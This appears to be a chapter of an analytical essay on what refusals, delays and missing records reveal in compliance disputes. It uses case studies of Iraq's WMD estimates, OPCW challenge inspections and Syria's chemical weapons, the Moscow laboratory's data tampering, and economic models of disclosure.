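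Weeks before UN inspectors returned in 2002, Iraqi officials reportedly gathered every document that showed a mismatch between the munitions Iraq had made and those it had used or destroyed. The documents filled 16 boxes, which went to the intelligence service to be hidden or disposed of. They would have shown a discrepancy that the inspectors already knew about, but if inspectors had caught staff moving the boxes, almost anyone would have concluded that Iraq was protecting a stockpile.

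### From gaps to stockpiles

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq probably had at least 100 tonnes of chemical agents and possibly 500, but admitted they had "little specific information". The WMD Commission traced the figures largely to gaps in Iraq's accounts and estimates of what it could produce. In 1999 analysts had used such gaps to put the stockpile at 10 to 100 tonnes, and had added that Iraq could make another 200 tonnes from chemicals it had not accounted for. That possible production became a basis for the 2002 estimate that Iraq already had at least 100 tonnes.

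The agencies also said Iraq had produced much of the stockpile in the past year. They based this mainly on satellite pictures of tanker trucks of a type that had once accompanied chemical weapons. Analysts saw more of these trucks in 2002 but did not realise how many more pictures the satellites were taking. A postwar review of one of the most suspicious sites found that the trucks there had been doing ordinary maintenance and supply work.

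Analysts also used one conclusion to support another. One senior analyst said that he and other chemical weapons specialists had been drifting towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. Then a defector code-named Curveball gave a fabricated account of mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the specialists reasoned that a country hiding one type of weapon was probably hiding the other.

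The commission did not blame analysts for suspecting Iraq, given its record. It objected that they "shifted the burden of proof" and required evidence that Iraq did not have weapons. American policy required Iraq to prove it had disarmed, but the commission thought intelligence analysts should have been more objective. A burden of proof can determine what happens to a state that fails to account for its weapons, but it is not evidence of whether the weapons exist.

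Analysts also came to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of successful deception. When Iraq said it was buying aluminium tubes for rockets, many dismissed this as a cover story for enriching uranium, although the tubes matched rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996. When satellite pictures contradicted Curveball, analysts assumed that Iraq had disguised the site. Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons, but officers discounted their reports as disinformation. In 12 years, the agencies produced no paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his stocks.

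### Which step failed

The initial suspicion was reasonable because Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had hidden an entire biological programme. Suppose an analyst put the chance of hidden weapons at 70% before considering the latest obstruction. If 90% of governments with hidden weapons would obstruct inspectors in this way, but only 20% of those without them would, the likelihood ratio is 4.5 and the probability rises to 91%.

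The mistake was to put the chance that a disarmed Iraq would obstruct at 20%. A disarmed government that feared Iran, had kept few records and employed terrified scientists was also very likely to obstruct. If the true figure was 75%, the likelihood ratio was only 1.2, and the probability that Iraq had weapons should have risen to about 74%. Analysts could hardly have known about the dumping near the palace, but they could have asked how a disarmed Iraq would behave.

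Even an estimate of 74% would have left Iraq looking guilty, so the obstruction was only part of the problem. The inspections of early 2003 should then have lowered the estimate. If inspectors had a 30% chance of finding no stockpile when Iraq had one, and a 100% chance when it did not, finding none would have lowered the probability to about 46%. But an analyst certain that Iraq could hide everything would have expected inspectors to find nothing in either case, so their results would not have changed the estimate. Iraq's past deception had already raised the starting estimate, and using it again to dismiss later evidence counted it twice.

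The least defensible step was inferring a quantity of weapons from missing records. An accounting gap is the amount a country may have produced minus the amount that inspectors can confirm it used or destroyed. The gap is the same size whether the remaining material is still stored or was destroyed without a record. Van Houtte warns that an inference can support general conclusions but not details. By that standard, Iraq's silence might have justified suspicion of a stockpile, but not an estimate of 100 to 500 tonnes.

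### South Africa's bombs

South Africa also destroyed its weapons in secret but was much more successful at convincing inspectors. It dismantled six nuclear bombs before joining the NPT in 1991 and destroyed many of the programme's documents. But it kept the uranium from the bombs and the production records of the plant that had enriched it. After admitting to the programme in 1993, it opened its former weapons sites and these records to the IAEA. Inspectors could compare the uranium they measured with what the plant should have made, so they depended less on the missing documents.

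In his February 2003 briefing, Blix credited South Africa's success to two years of "wholehearted cooperation" with inspectors. A South African delegation was in Baghdad that month to explain its approach. Iraq could not have fully copied it by then, because it had already dumped its anthrax in the ground and had never kept proper records of the destruction. Letting inspectors watch the destruction in 1991 would have been simpler, but in 2003 Iraq could still have shown them the dumping site at Radwaniyah and let them question Taha's staff.

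## Refused access and missing declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Nuclear inspectors and their hosts argued about military secrecy at Nyongbyon and Parchin. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, settles much of that argument in advance. It requires members to declare and destroy any chemical weapons they have, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they do. The OPCW's inspectors belong to a Technical Secretariat under a director-general, and its member states make decisions in a Conference of all members and a smaller Executive Council. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not.

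### How a challenge inspection works

The accusing state sends the Council and the director-general a request that explains what it suspects and why. Article IX of the convention, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, requires the director-general to notify the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. No inspector may be a national of either state. The accusing state may propose an observer. The accused state can refuse the observer, but the final report must then record the refusal.

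*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, which sets out the detailed timetable. The accuser draws a perimeter around the area it wants inspected. A host that objects has 24 hours from the team's arrival in the country to propose another perimeter, which must contain all of the original one. Even if the two sides still disagree, the host must bring the inspectors to the site within 36 hours of their arrival. If there is no agreement after another 72 hours, the host's perimeter becomes final. The accuser loses little by this, because the host must still allow access inside the original perimeter within 108 hours of the team's arrival.

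A violator could move a good deal of equipment in four and a half days, so the rules also cover the exits. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the host must start recording the vehicles that leave, and the inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter. They can film the traffic, inspect departing vehicles within limits, and take air and soil samples just outside the perimeter. But staff and their private cars may leave unsearched, and nobody has to record traffic for roughly the first day after the notice. A violator could probably remove a small stock of poison in that time, though traces of its production would be harder to remove.

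Under managed access, the host and the inspectors negotiate what the team may see inside the perimeter. The host may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit the analysis of a sample to whether certain listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. Under "random selective access", the host lets the inspectors enter only a set number of buildings, but they choose which ones. If they may enter 10 of 40 buildings and choose at random, they have a 25% chance of finding weapons stored in a single building, and a 59% chance of finding at least one store if there are three. The method is weak against a single hidden store unless the inspectors have a good idea where to look.

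A host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort to provide alternative means" of addressing the suspicion. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The host may protect its national security, but Part X forbids it to use this right to conceal a violation.

This duty makes a refusal much stronger evidence of a violation. Suppose a host could choose only between full access and none, and 90% of violators and 60% of compliant states would refuse. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a refusal raises a 20% probability of violation to 27%. If the host may cover its secrets during a visit, perhaps only 10% of compliant states would still reject every alternative to full access, compared with 80% of violators. The ratio is then 8, and a refusal raises the same 20% to 67%. Agreeing to a visit is weaker evidence of compliance, because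 a violator can let inspectors in and cover the incriminating machine.

A government could also abuse the procedure to look around a rival's laboratories. The Council can therefore stop an inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request if it finds the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention. Stopping it requires the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 out of 41, so an accused state with only a few allies cannot block the visit. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. After an inspection, the Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request one and, if so, whether it should bear some of the cost.

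The inspectors' final report must cover what they found and how far the host state cooperated. The Council can then criticise a refusal of access without deciding what inspectors would have found, much as the State Department did when Russia refused inspections of its missile bases.

There is no public record of a challenge inspection since the convention took effect, although members have accused each other of violations. One likely reason is that the accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. Some officials and analysts fear that the procedure will not deter violations if it is never used. Without a known challenge inspection, nobody knows how well managed access would work against a determined violator. In Syria, the convention's hardest case, investigators worked under special mandates rather than the challenge inspection procedure.

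### Syria's shifting declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin reportedly killed more than 1,000 people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The Security Council ordered it to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons. Bashar al-Assad's government declared 26 locations. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities on Syria's list, and all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 were destroyed abroad.

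The dispute was over what Syria had left out of its declaration, which a Declaration Assessment Team began checking in 2014. Al-Bab (2021) reported that Syria had amended the declaration 17 times by September 2021 because of the investigators' discoveries, and UN News (2025) reported 20 amendments in total under Assad. The Secretariat raised 26 issues, and Syria's answers settled only seven.

A series of corrections that follow the inspectors' discoveries suggests that a state is admitting only what it can no longer deny. A government could make honest mistakes about an old weapons programme during a civil war, but an honest government would probably find some of them before the inspectors did.

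The Secretariat reported for years that it could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete, and it described the missing agents and munitions as "potentially undeclared". Syria held the production records, so an issue stayed open until Syria explained it. An open issue was not a finding that Syria had kept weapons, just as the nuclear inspectors' "not able to verify" was not a finding of a violation.

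### What the attribution reports relied on

Investigations of the attacks produced stronger evidence. In 2018 the OPCW's members set up an Investigation and Identification Team to establish who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of them and chlorine in the third, which hit a hospital.

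Syria was supposed to have given up all its sarin by 2017. Al-Bab (2025) points out that if its air force dropped some that year, Syria had either kept an undeclared stock or resumed production. Abdulghany writes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that the Council drew the same conclusion in 2020. This conclusion was based on what investigators had found rather than on what Syria withheld, so it was not an adverse inference. It was also much stronger than anything investigators could have inferred from the 19 open issues.

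Investigators linked attacks to the Syrian government through chemistry, weapons and aircraft. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* reports that Syria's process for making sarin used a stabiliser called hexamine, and that investigators connected it to both Ghouta and Ltamenah. The team's fifth report, published in January 2026, examined an attack on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The team compared several hypotheses and concluded that a Syrian military helicopter dropped at least one yellow gas cylinder, which struck a cave system between 19:00 and 19:40, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026).

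Assad's government did not cooperate with the team, and no team member entered Syria on official business until February 2025. The government's silence was most revealing on matters that routine records should have covered. Air forces keep flight records and bases keep logs, and the OPCW has since asked Syria's new government for such documents. If no helicopter had been flying near Kafr Zeita that evening, the old government could have used its records to show it. The ICJ reasoned the same way in *Diallo*. But missing flight records could not have shown that a cylinder fell on the caves or what it contained, so the government's silence could only add to the other evidence.

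The five reports attribute six attacks to Assad's forces and one, at Marea in 2015, to the Islamic State group. They all use the "reasonable grounds" standard, as the United Nations mission on Myanmar did.

### Delay and lost cylinders at Douma

The dispute over access was sharpest after an attack on 7 April 2018 in Douma, a town near Damascus that government forces were retaking from rebels. Dozens of people died. A separate OPCW fact-finding team reached Damascus on 14 April but did not enter Douma until 21 April. Syria and Russia, whose forces now controlled the town, blamed the delay on the danger. Western governments suspected them of using the delay to tamper with the site.

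The delay by itself is weak evidence of guilt. The town had been a battlefield days earlier, and someone shot at a United Nations security team that went ahead of the inspectors on 18 April. The delay also did not destroy the most useful evidence. Chlorine gas disperses within hours, but two yellow cylinders were still in the damaged buildings, and the inspectors could test wood and concrete for traces of the gas. They concluded in 2019 that the attackers had probably used chlorine.

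The conclusion was disputed even inside the OPCW, where a staff member argued in a leaked assessment that the cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from the air. The Investigation and Identification Team considered whether the attack was staged, but in January 2023 it rejected that possibility and attributed the attack to a Syrian air force helicopter.

By then the cylinders no longer existed. Syria had kept them, and the Secretariat had told it not to open or move them without permission. In July 2021 Syria reported that an air strike the month before had destroyed them at a military site, about 60 kilometres from where inspectors had last seen them. Syria was not responsible for the strike, but it had moved the cylinders against an explicit instruction. Moving them would support an adverse inference if the inspectors had never seen them. But the inspectors had examined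 them in 2018, so less evidence was lost and an inference would have added little.

### The suspension of April 2021

In July 2020, the Council responded to the Ltamenah report by giving Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in the attacks, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and resolve every open issue about its original declaration. Syria did none of these things.

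On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in the organisation. The Oman Observer reported that 87 countries voted for the motion, 15, including Syria, Russia, China and Iran, voted against, and 34 abstained. No member had received such a sanction before. Syria remained a member, kept all its obligations, and could still attend meetings and submit documents.

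The suspension's legal basis was Article XII, which lets the Conference suspend the rights of a member that fails to carry out a request to correct a compliance problem, together with the Conference's general powers over compliance in Article VIII. The missed deadline therefore triggered the suspension. But the Council had made its request because of the attacks, and the decision's title refers to both "possession and use". *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) quotes an OPCW statement that gave both the incomplete declaration and the confirmed use of chemical weapons as reasons. The suspension thus punished both, though its legal ground was non-cooperation. Syria could regain its rights by making full disclosures, even though these could not undo the attacks.

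Syria could not have met the three demands if it really had no sarin in 2017, because they required it to declare where it had stored the sarin that fell on Ltamenah. An innocent government would also have missed the deadline, so missing it was hardly further evidence of guilt. The fairness of the suspension therefore depended almost entirely on whether the attribution report was right.

Syria and Russia repeatedly denied that Syria had used chemical weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026). They also argued that the convention gave the OPCW no authority to assign blame, and that its investigators relied on remote interviews and on samples from groups hostile to the Syrian government.

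The objection that the attribution team lacked authority has some basis, because the convention does not mention such a team. But Article VIII gives the Conference a broad responsibility for compliance, and it is hard to see how members could respond to an attack without asking who carried it out. The objection to the team's evidence is weaker coming from Syria, which could have let the investigators in. The Gambia gave a similar answer when Myanmar complained about gaps in the United Nations' evidence. Syria's refusal did not make second-hand samples more reliable, however, so the team still had to check them against other evidence.

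Al-Bab reported in 2021 that the suspension had made Assad's government less cooperative and that Syria was obstructing the inspectors on several fronts. For example, Syria refused a visa to one of the Declaration Assessment Team's leading experts, which held up talks about the declaration for years. The government probably preferred losing its vote in The Hague to confessing to war crimes, which it would have had to do to get the vote back.

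### What the new government disclosed

After Assad's fall, Syria's new government opened the country to OPCW inspectors from March 2025. The OPCW believed more than 100 undeclared locations might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. By May 2026, its teams had visited more than 20 declared and suspected locations and found chemical warfare agents in buried barrels. Former weapons experts also told them that Syria's old declaration was incomplete.

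The main discovery came that month at undeclared sites in central and northern coastal Syria. Abdulghany, who writes for the Syrian Network for Human Rights, an advocacy group, reports that inspectors recovered more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with hexamine, ingredients for sarin, and equipment for mixing and storing it. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* adds that the bombs matched those dropped on Ltamenah and on Khan Shaykhun, the site of another sarin attack in 2017. Syria amended its declaration on 15 June to include new facilities, munitions and storage sites.

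This confirmed that Assad's declaration was false and that the Council was right to reason that a country using sarin in 2017 must have had undeclared weapons. It also supports the attribution reports, though less directly, because possessing a type of bomb does not prove who dropped one on a particular day. It has little bearing on Douma, where the weapon was chlorine, a common industrial chemical.

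Russia was not persuaded, and its delegate told the Security Council in June 2026 that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself" and was assigning blame too quickly. A version of this objection is reasonable, since the new Syrian government gains from blaming Assad and wants sanctions relief. But inspectors found the munitions themselves, of types they had described years earlier, and the documents found with them can be checked against samples and witnesses.

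A change of government let outsiders test a suspicion about Syria, as it did at Dair Alzour, and both suspicions were right. The two results should not count as independent evidence about how states behave, because the same government was hiding things in both cases.

On 29 June 2026, after more than a year of open access, 19 of the 26 issues were still unresolved. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, does not expect ever to produce a completely accurate declaration. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that he partly blames Israeli air strikes, some of which hit chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall. Evidence has also disappeared under the new government. Early in 2026, the army began investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had vanished from a site near Aleppo. The loss would have looked like concealment under Assad, but it is less suspicious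 now because Syria itself reported the investigation and has let inspectors into other sites.

These losses also show how little can be inferred from an unresolved issue alone. Assad's government left 19 issues open because it was hiding weapons, and its successor still had 19 open in June 2026 although it was helping the inspectors look for those weapons. The two governments differed in how they responded to requests they could meet.

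The OPCW's members eventually made a similar distinction. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after completing all three measures, which it still had not done. In November 2025 the Conference let the Council decide whether to restore the rights "taking into account any progress made", according to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), and added that this set no precedent. The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal with 67 sponsors.

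Syria has now resumed destroying its chemical weapons. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported in September that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first destroyed since 2014. In October the government said it had given the OPCW about 100,000 documents (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*). In November it destroyed a first chemical missile under the inspectors' supervision, the state news agency reported (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*). If the Council had insisted on the original terms, Syria might have stayed suspended indefinitely over records that Assad's officials destroyed or never kept.

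## The deleted data of the Moscow anti-doping laboratory

In a dispute over Russian sport, inspectors could check the Moscow laboratory's database against an earlier copy, because a whistleblower had supplied much of the data before someone altered it. Inspectors who find a gap in a record rarely have another copy to compare. The case is the closest precedent for tampering with digital logs under an international compliance agreement. The agreement, the World Anti-Doping Code, is a contract rather than a treaty. National anti-doping agencies and sports federations sign it, and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), a private Swiss foundation, monitors their compliance.

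### What Russia had to hand over

In 2016 Grigory Rodchenkov, a former director of the Moscow anti-doping laboratory, alleged that it had protected Russian athletes who doped. Richard McLaren, a law professor whom WADA appointed to investigate, agreed. When a first test suggested a banned substance, a deputy sports minister decided whether to "save" the athlete. If he chose to, the laboratory reported the sample as clean and falsified the result in its database, the Laboratory Information Management System (LIMS).

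The falsification was evidently incomplete. In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of LIMS data from January 2012 to August 2015, which still contained suspicious initial test results that the laboratory had neither reported nor followed up. In a legal note, WADA (2021) explained that it wanted the laboratory's own database to prosecute the athletes who had benefited. An initial test only raises a suspicion, so WADA also wanted the testing instruments' raw data and access to the stored samples, which could have cleared some athletes and convicted others.

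WADA declared Russia's national anti-doping agency, RUSADA, non-compliant in 2015. It reinstated RUSADA in September 2018 on condition that RUSADA and the sports ministry "procure" an authentic copy of the laboratory's database and the underlying test data by 31 December. Neither objected, although the Russian Investigative Committee, a police agency that answers to the president, controlled the laboratory. A WADA team went to Moscow on 17 December but could not agree on terms of access. A second team copied more than 23 terabytes of data between 10 and 17 January 2019, and in April Russia sent 2,262 stored samples.

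### A month of alterations

*WADA v. RUSADA* (2020), the Court of Arbitration for Sport award that decided the dispute, details the changes to the data. On 17 December, the day the first team landed, the laboratory's system administrator, Evgeniy Mochalov, set the LIMS server's clock back to November 2015, and files changed while the clock was wrong. He also deleted at least 450 backups of the database, overwrote free disk space with zeros so that nobody could recover what it had held, and removed the commands from the server's log.

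Another 19,982 files and folders disappeared between 1 and 9 January. On 8 January Mochalov set the clock to May 2015 and replaced the database with an earlier version, which then appeared to have been there since that month. When he tried to restore the correct date, he mixed up the day and the month and set the clock to 1 August 2019. On 16 January, while WADA's team was in the building copying data, he backdated a second server, formatted one of its disks and overwrote the free space on another.

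Between late November and 10 January, someone had also altered three of the laboratory's more than 11,000 internal messages, added ten and deleted 25. The new text made it look as though Rodchenkov and his deputy, Timofey Sobolevsky, had faked positive tests to extort money from athletes. One colleague's note, "Tim, we will soon be giving it", became a long message from Sobolevsky about "creating the appearance of dirty samples". The deleted messages implicated another employee, Evgeny Kudryavtsev, who was a witness against Rodchenkov in other cases.

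Russia's sports minister pointed WADA to the incriminating messages in August 2019. This was a mistake because WADA could check the whistleblower's copy of the data, which did not contain them.

### How investigators proved the tampering

A difference between two copies does not show which one is genuine. Paul Wang, an expert RUSADA hired, objected that WADA had assumed the whistleblower's copy was authentic. WADA had not documented who had handled the copy, and withheld some of the files to protect its source.

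The laboratory's own disks provided an independent check. Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of its location, and the contents remain until new data overwrites them. WADA's analysts and experts from the University of Lausanne could therefore recover parts of the database that Mochalov had replaced. According to WADA, whenever the two copies disagreed about a test result, the recovered tables supported the whistleblower's copy. A recovered activity log also contained the original wording of the three altered messages.

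A forger would therefore have had to plant the same data on the laboratory's server, which Russian police had secured in June 2016. Wang suggested that the whistleblower might have planted it, but the panel's president said there was no evidence of that. Wang had no other explanation when asked for one, even a theoretical one.

The altered messages also had technical flaws. Their identification numbers were out of sequence. Where the new text was too long for the original space, the system had split it between two locations, which it had not done with any other message.

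Two recovered backups helped to date changes in the test results. The 6 January backup matched the whistleblower's copy, while the 9 January backup matched what WADA received. Between those dates, a track athlete's ratio of testosterone to a related hormone dropped from more than 4:1 to 2.3:1, below the level that calls for further investigation. A skater's confirmed positive for furosemide, a banned diuretic, disappeared, and so did the confirmation of a curler's ratio of more than 7:1.

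RUSADA complained that it could not defend itself properly because it had not received the whole of the whistleblower's copy. The arbitrators held that WADA had proved enough tampering for a breach without relying on that copy. They did use it to establish the ten added messages and the 25 deletions, which was reasonable because the copy had already matched the disks where the two could be compared.

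The comparison could not reveal everything that was missing. The whistleblower's data began in 2012, so WADA had nothing to compare with the databases for 2008 to 2011, which disappeared from the server on 9 January. Nobody knows what data the zeros replaced. RUSADA also pointed out that WADA's experts had no forensic way to tell whether someone had altered a raw instrument file. An outside copy can prove a deletion only if it contains the deleted item, and the same would be true of duplicate AI training logs.

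### Russia's explanations

RUSADA did not dispute what Mochalov had done to the servers, but maintained that he was repairing an unstable system and that no relevant test results had changed. A report by the security company Kaspersky, which RUSADA itself had filed, found no sign of instability in those two months. Russian experts said Mochalov had deleted the backups to free up disk space, but about 93% of the disk was already free. He called the January deletions routine maintenance, but WADA's experts found no similar deletions at the start of earlier years, and 79% of the deleted files dated from between 2008 and 2017.

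Mochalov also said that he normally removed unusual commands from the log so that he would not run them again by accident. This might explain why commands were missing from the log, but it does not explain why he needed to overwrite a disk with zeros on the day the inspectors landed.

The arbitrators gave most weight to the circumstances. WADA and Russia had exchanged letters about preserving the data's integrity, so an administrator who had to make emergency repairs should have recorded them and told the visitors at once. They considered his failure to do so enough reason to reject his account. Under the American rule on lost electronic information, the timing would also be strong evidence of an intent to deprive the other party of the information.

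Mochalov did not testify. On the eve of the hearing in November 2020, the arbitrators were told that he had severe pneumonia, but RUSADA produced no medical evidence. They gave his written statement very little weight because WADA could not question him. They did not infer, or need to infer, that he would have admitted tampering.

Russia had supplied more data in October 2019 to support its account. WADA's experts found that someone had altered this data too, days before Russia delivered it, and that it included the fabricated messages. RUSADA did not rely on the October data at the hearing.

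The forged messages about extortion were the strongest evidence of bad faith. An administrator might delete files for many innocent reasons, but repairing a database would not add such messages. The arbitrators treated the forgery as a reason to doubt the innocent explanations for the other changes, which seems fair because it happened in the same database over the same weeks. The forgery did not show who had ordered the changes, and WADA acknowledged that it could not identify those responsible.

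### The ban and the award

WADA's compliance committee called this "an extremely serious case of non-compliance", according to the Sports Integrity Initiative (2019). On 9 December 2019, WADA's executive committee unanimously accepted the compliance committee's recommendation of a four-year ban (Jiwani, *WADA bans Russia from major global competitions for four years*). Russia could not host major events or fly its flag at them, and its officials could not attend. Russian athletes could compete only as neutrals, and only if they showed that they were not implicated in the non-compliance.

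RUSADA disputed the decision, so the ban did not take effect until the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne had ruled. The rules set the standard of proof at the balance of probabilities. RUSADA wanted the stricter standard of ordinary Swiss law, under which the arbitrators must be convinced on objective grounds. On 17 December 2020, the arbitrators found that WADA had met both standards. They described the changes as "deliberate, sophisticated and brazen" and concluded that they were meant to hide evidence of the doping scheme or to interfere with WADA's analysis.

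RUSADA had no access to the laboratory, and WADA did not accuse it of touching the data. RUSADA's director general had written in September 2019 that "we were betrayed". The arbitrators still held RUSADA responsible, because it was obliged to ensure that authentic data was delivered, no matter who held it. They reasoned that the system would otherwise be "toothless", since a government could sabotage its own anti-doping agency without consequences.

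An adverse inference normally requires that the party controlled the evidence. RUSADA did not, but its liability did not depend on such an inference. Its breach was the failure to deliver authentic data, regardless of what the missing data contained. The arbitrators therefore said they did not strictly need to decide whether any test results had changed, although they found that some had.

The arbitrators did not doubt the tampering, but they halved the ban to two years. They accepted that the rules allowed four years and that the breach "could hardly be more serious". But the standard penalties for such a breach were shorter, for example a year's exclusion from sports boards, and the penalties as a whole had to be proportionate. WADA had also said that it wanted the ban to cover only one summer and one winter Olympics, and two years were enough for both because the pandemic had delayed the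 Tokyo Games to 2021. The arbitrators also exempted the Youth Olympics, because those competitors were very unlikely to have taken part in the old scheme.

The Court of Arbitration for Sport also fined RUSADA 10% of its 2019 income or $100,000, whichever was lower. RUSADA (2021) called the assessment of the facts "flawed and one-sided" but decided not to challenge the award.

One of the orders required RUSADA to do "everything possible" to find the authentic data. According to Athletics Illustrated, RUSADA replied that it had no jurisdiction over the laboratory's data. Holding RUSADA responsible for the government's conduct justified a penalty but did not give it the power to recover the files.

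### What the tampering proved about individual athletes

The arbitrators refused to make athletes prove they were not implicated. An athlete might have had to search 23 terabytes of data for any mention of their name, and WADA had not explained how this would work or what it would cost. WADA had also held the whistleblower's copy for three years, so it could already have passed evidence against particular athletes to the bodies that prosecute them.

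Their decision was also sound as a matter of evidence. The changes affected samples from thousands of athletes, and WADA selected 298 cases for further investigation. The athletes did not control the laboratory. If an athlete's file was one of nearly 20,000 deleted, its loss is almost no evidence about that athlete, because clean athletes' files could have been deleted too. Deleting a single positive result and leaving the results around it is much more suspicious. But investigators can recognise a selective deletion only if they recover the original result or have another copy, and that result is then better evidence than the deletion.

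Prosecutors therefore had to build a case against each athlete. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *Howman LIMS Cases a Milestone for Integrity in Sport* describes the cases in athletics as resting on forensic data and whistleblower testimony. According to SwimSwam's *Seven Russian Aquatic Athletes Among More than 300 Sanctioned*, WADA says many of the cases resulted from its recovery of large amounts of manipulated or deleted data. In those cases, the tampering had not removed the evidence.

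By 30 April 2026, 23 anti-doping organisations had imposed 302 sanctions on 291 Russian athletes, and four cases were still awaiting judgment. The Star's *Doping-Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA* (2026) reported that weightlifting accounted for 107 of the cases and athletics for 93. These totals do not show how many of the cases involved missing data.

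An earlier WADA count listed 203 athletes with sanctions, 73 facing charges and 182 cases under investigation, or 458 in all. If the two counts cover the same group, roughly 160 cases ended without a sanction. Some of those athletes were probably innocent, and others may have escaped because the deletions removed the evidence against them. The arbitrators had warned that it would "never be possible to know" how many cheats had avoided detection. RUSADA was penalized for that uncertainty, but individual athletes still got the benefit of the doubt.

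## What refusal reveals when silence is expected to count against a party

The odds calculations in earlier sections treated refusal rates as fixed. But a compliant party that expects silence to count against it may decide to answer, which changes what the remaining refusals reveal. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that in ideal conditions, where evidence is free to show and impossible to fake, everyone with anything better than the worst evidence discloses it.

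### How silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may label the box or leave it blank, but may not lie. A seller with three apples could have written "at least three", so buyers can conclude that a blank box is empty. A label that reads "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best to state the true number.

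The same reasoning applies to inspections. Suppose parties' compliance quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each party's records would show its quality exactly. Each party wants the inspectors to rate it as highly as possible. If only parties above 0.9 disclosed their records, the silent ones would average 0.45. Every silent party above 0.45 would then do better to disclose. That would cut the average of the remaining silent parties to about 0.23, and more would disclose. Economists call this unravelling, and it stops only when inspectors can infer from a party's silence that its compliance is the worst.

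Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal data but not misreport it. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. Milgrom suggested that such models could also describe regulatory decisions and courtroom battles.

The judge in *Armory v Delamirie* told the jury to presume that the jewel was of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced it. That seemed too harsh as a matter of evidence, but the inference is stronger once goldsmiths expect the presumption. A goldsmith with a middling stone would then produce it to avoid paying for the finest, so failing to produce the jewel suggests that it was a fine one, as long as the goldsmith still has it.

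Unravelling assumes that the party has the evidence and that the inspectors know it does. It also assumes that the party can show the evidence without any burden and that the inspectors can verify it. The inspectors must notice when something is missing and draw the right conclusion, and the party must want to look as compliant as possible. At least one of these assumptions usually fails in real disputes.

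### When evidence is costly to show

Suppose that disclosure costs a party 0.2 on the same scale, perhaps because the records contain commercial secrets. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, derives what happens, following models that Jovanovic and Verrecchia published in the early 1980s. A party discloses only if its quality minus the cost is at least as high as the rating it would get for silence. Let $T$ be the quality at which the two are equal. Everyone below $T$ stays silent, and because qualities are spread evenly, these parties average $T/2$. So

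$$T - 0.2 = \frac{T}{2}, \qquad T = 0.4$$

The silent parties have an average quality of 0.2, so each is rated 0.2. A party with a quality of 0.3 would be left with only 0.1 after paying the cost of speaking, so it prefers to stay silent.

Silence still lowers an inspector's estimate of a party's quality, but it no longer shows that the party is the worst. Suppose a quality below 0.1 counts as a violation, so that 10% of all parties are violators. They all stay silent, but so do the compliant parties between 0.1 and 0.4, who are three times as numerous, so a silent party has a 25% chance of being a violator. If the cost of disclosing rises to 0.5, even a perfect party gains nothing by disclosing. Every party can then stay silent, and silence gives no information about quality. A state that refuses all foreign inspectors as settled policy may be in this position.

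### When there may be nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why some managers withhold forecasts even though publishing them would not reduce their firms' earnings. His answer was that outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

Suppose disclosure is free again, but half of all parties have no records, for reasons unrelated to their compliance, and cannot prove this. These parties have an average quality of 0.5. The silent group also includes parties that have records but whose quality is below $T$. They make up $T/2$ of all parties and average $T/2$. Inspectors rate a silent party at the average of the whole group, and a party at the threshold is indifferent between that rating and its own quality:

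$$T = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{T}{2}\cdot\tfrac{T}{2}}{\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{T}{2}}$$

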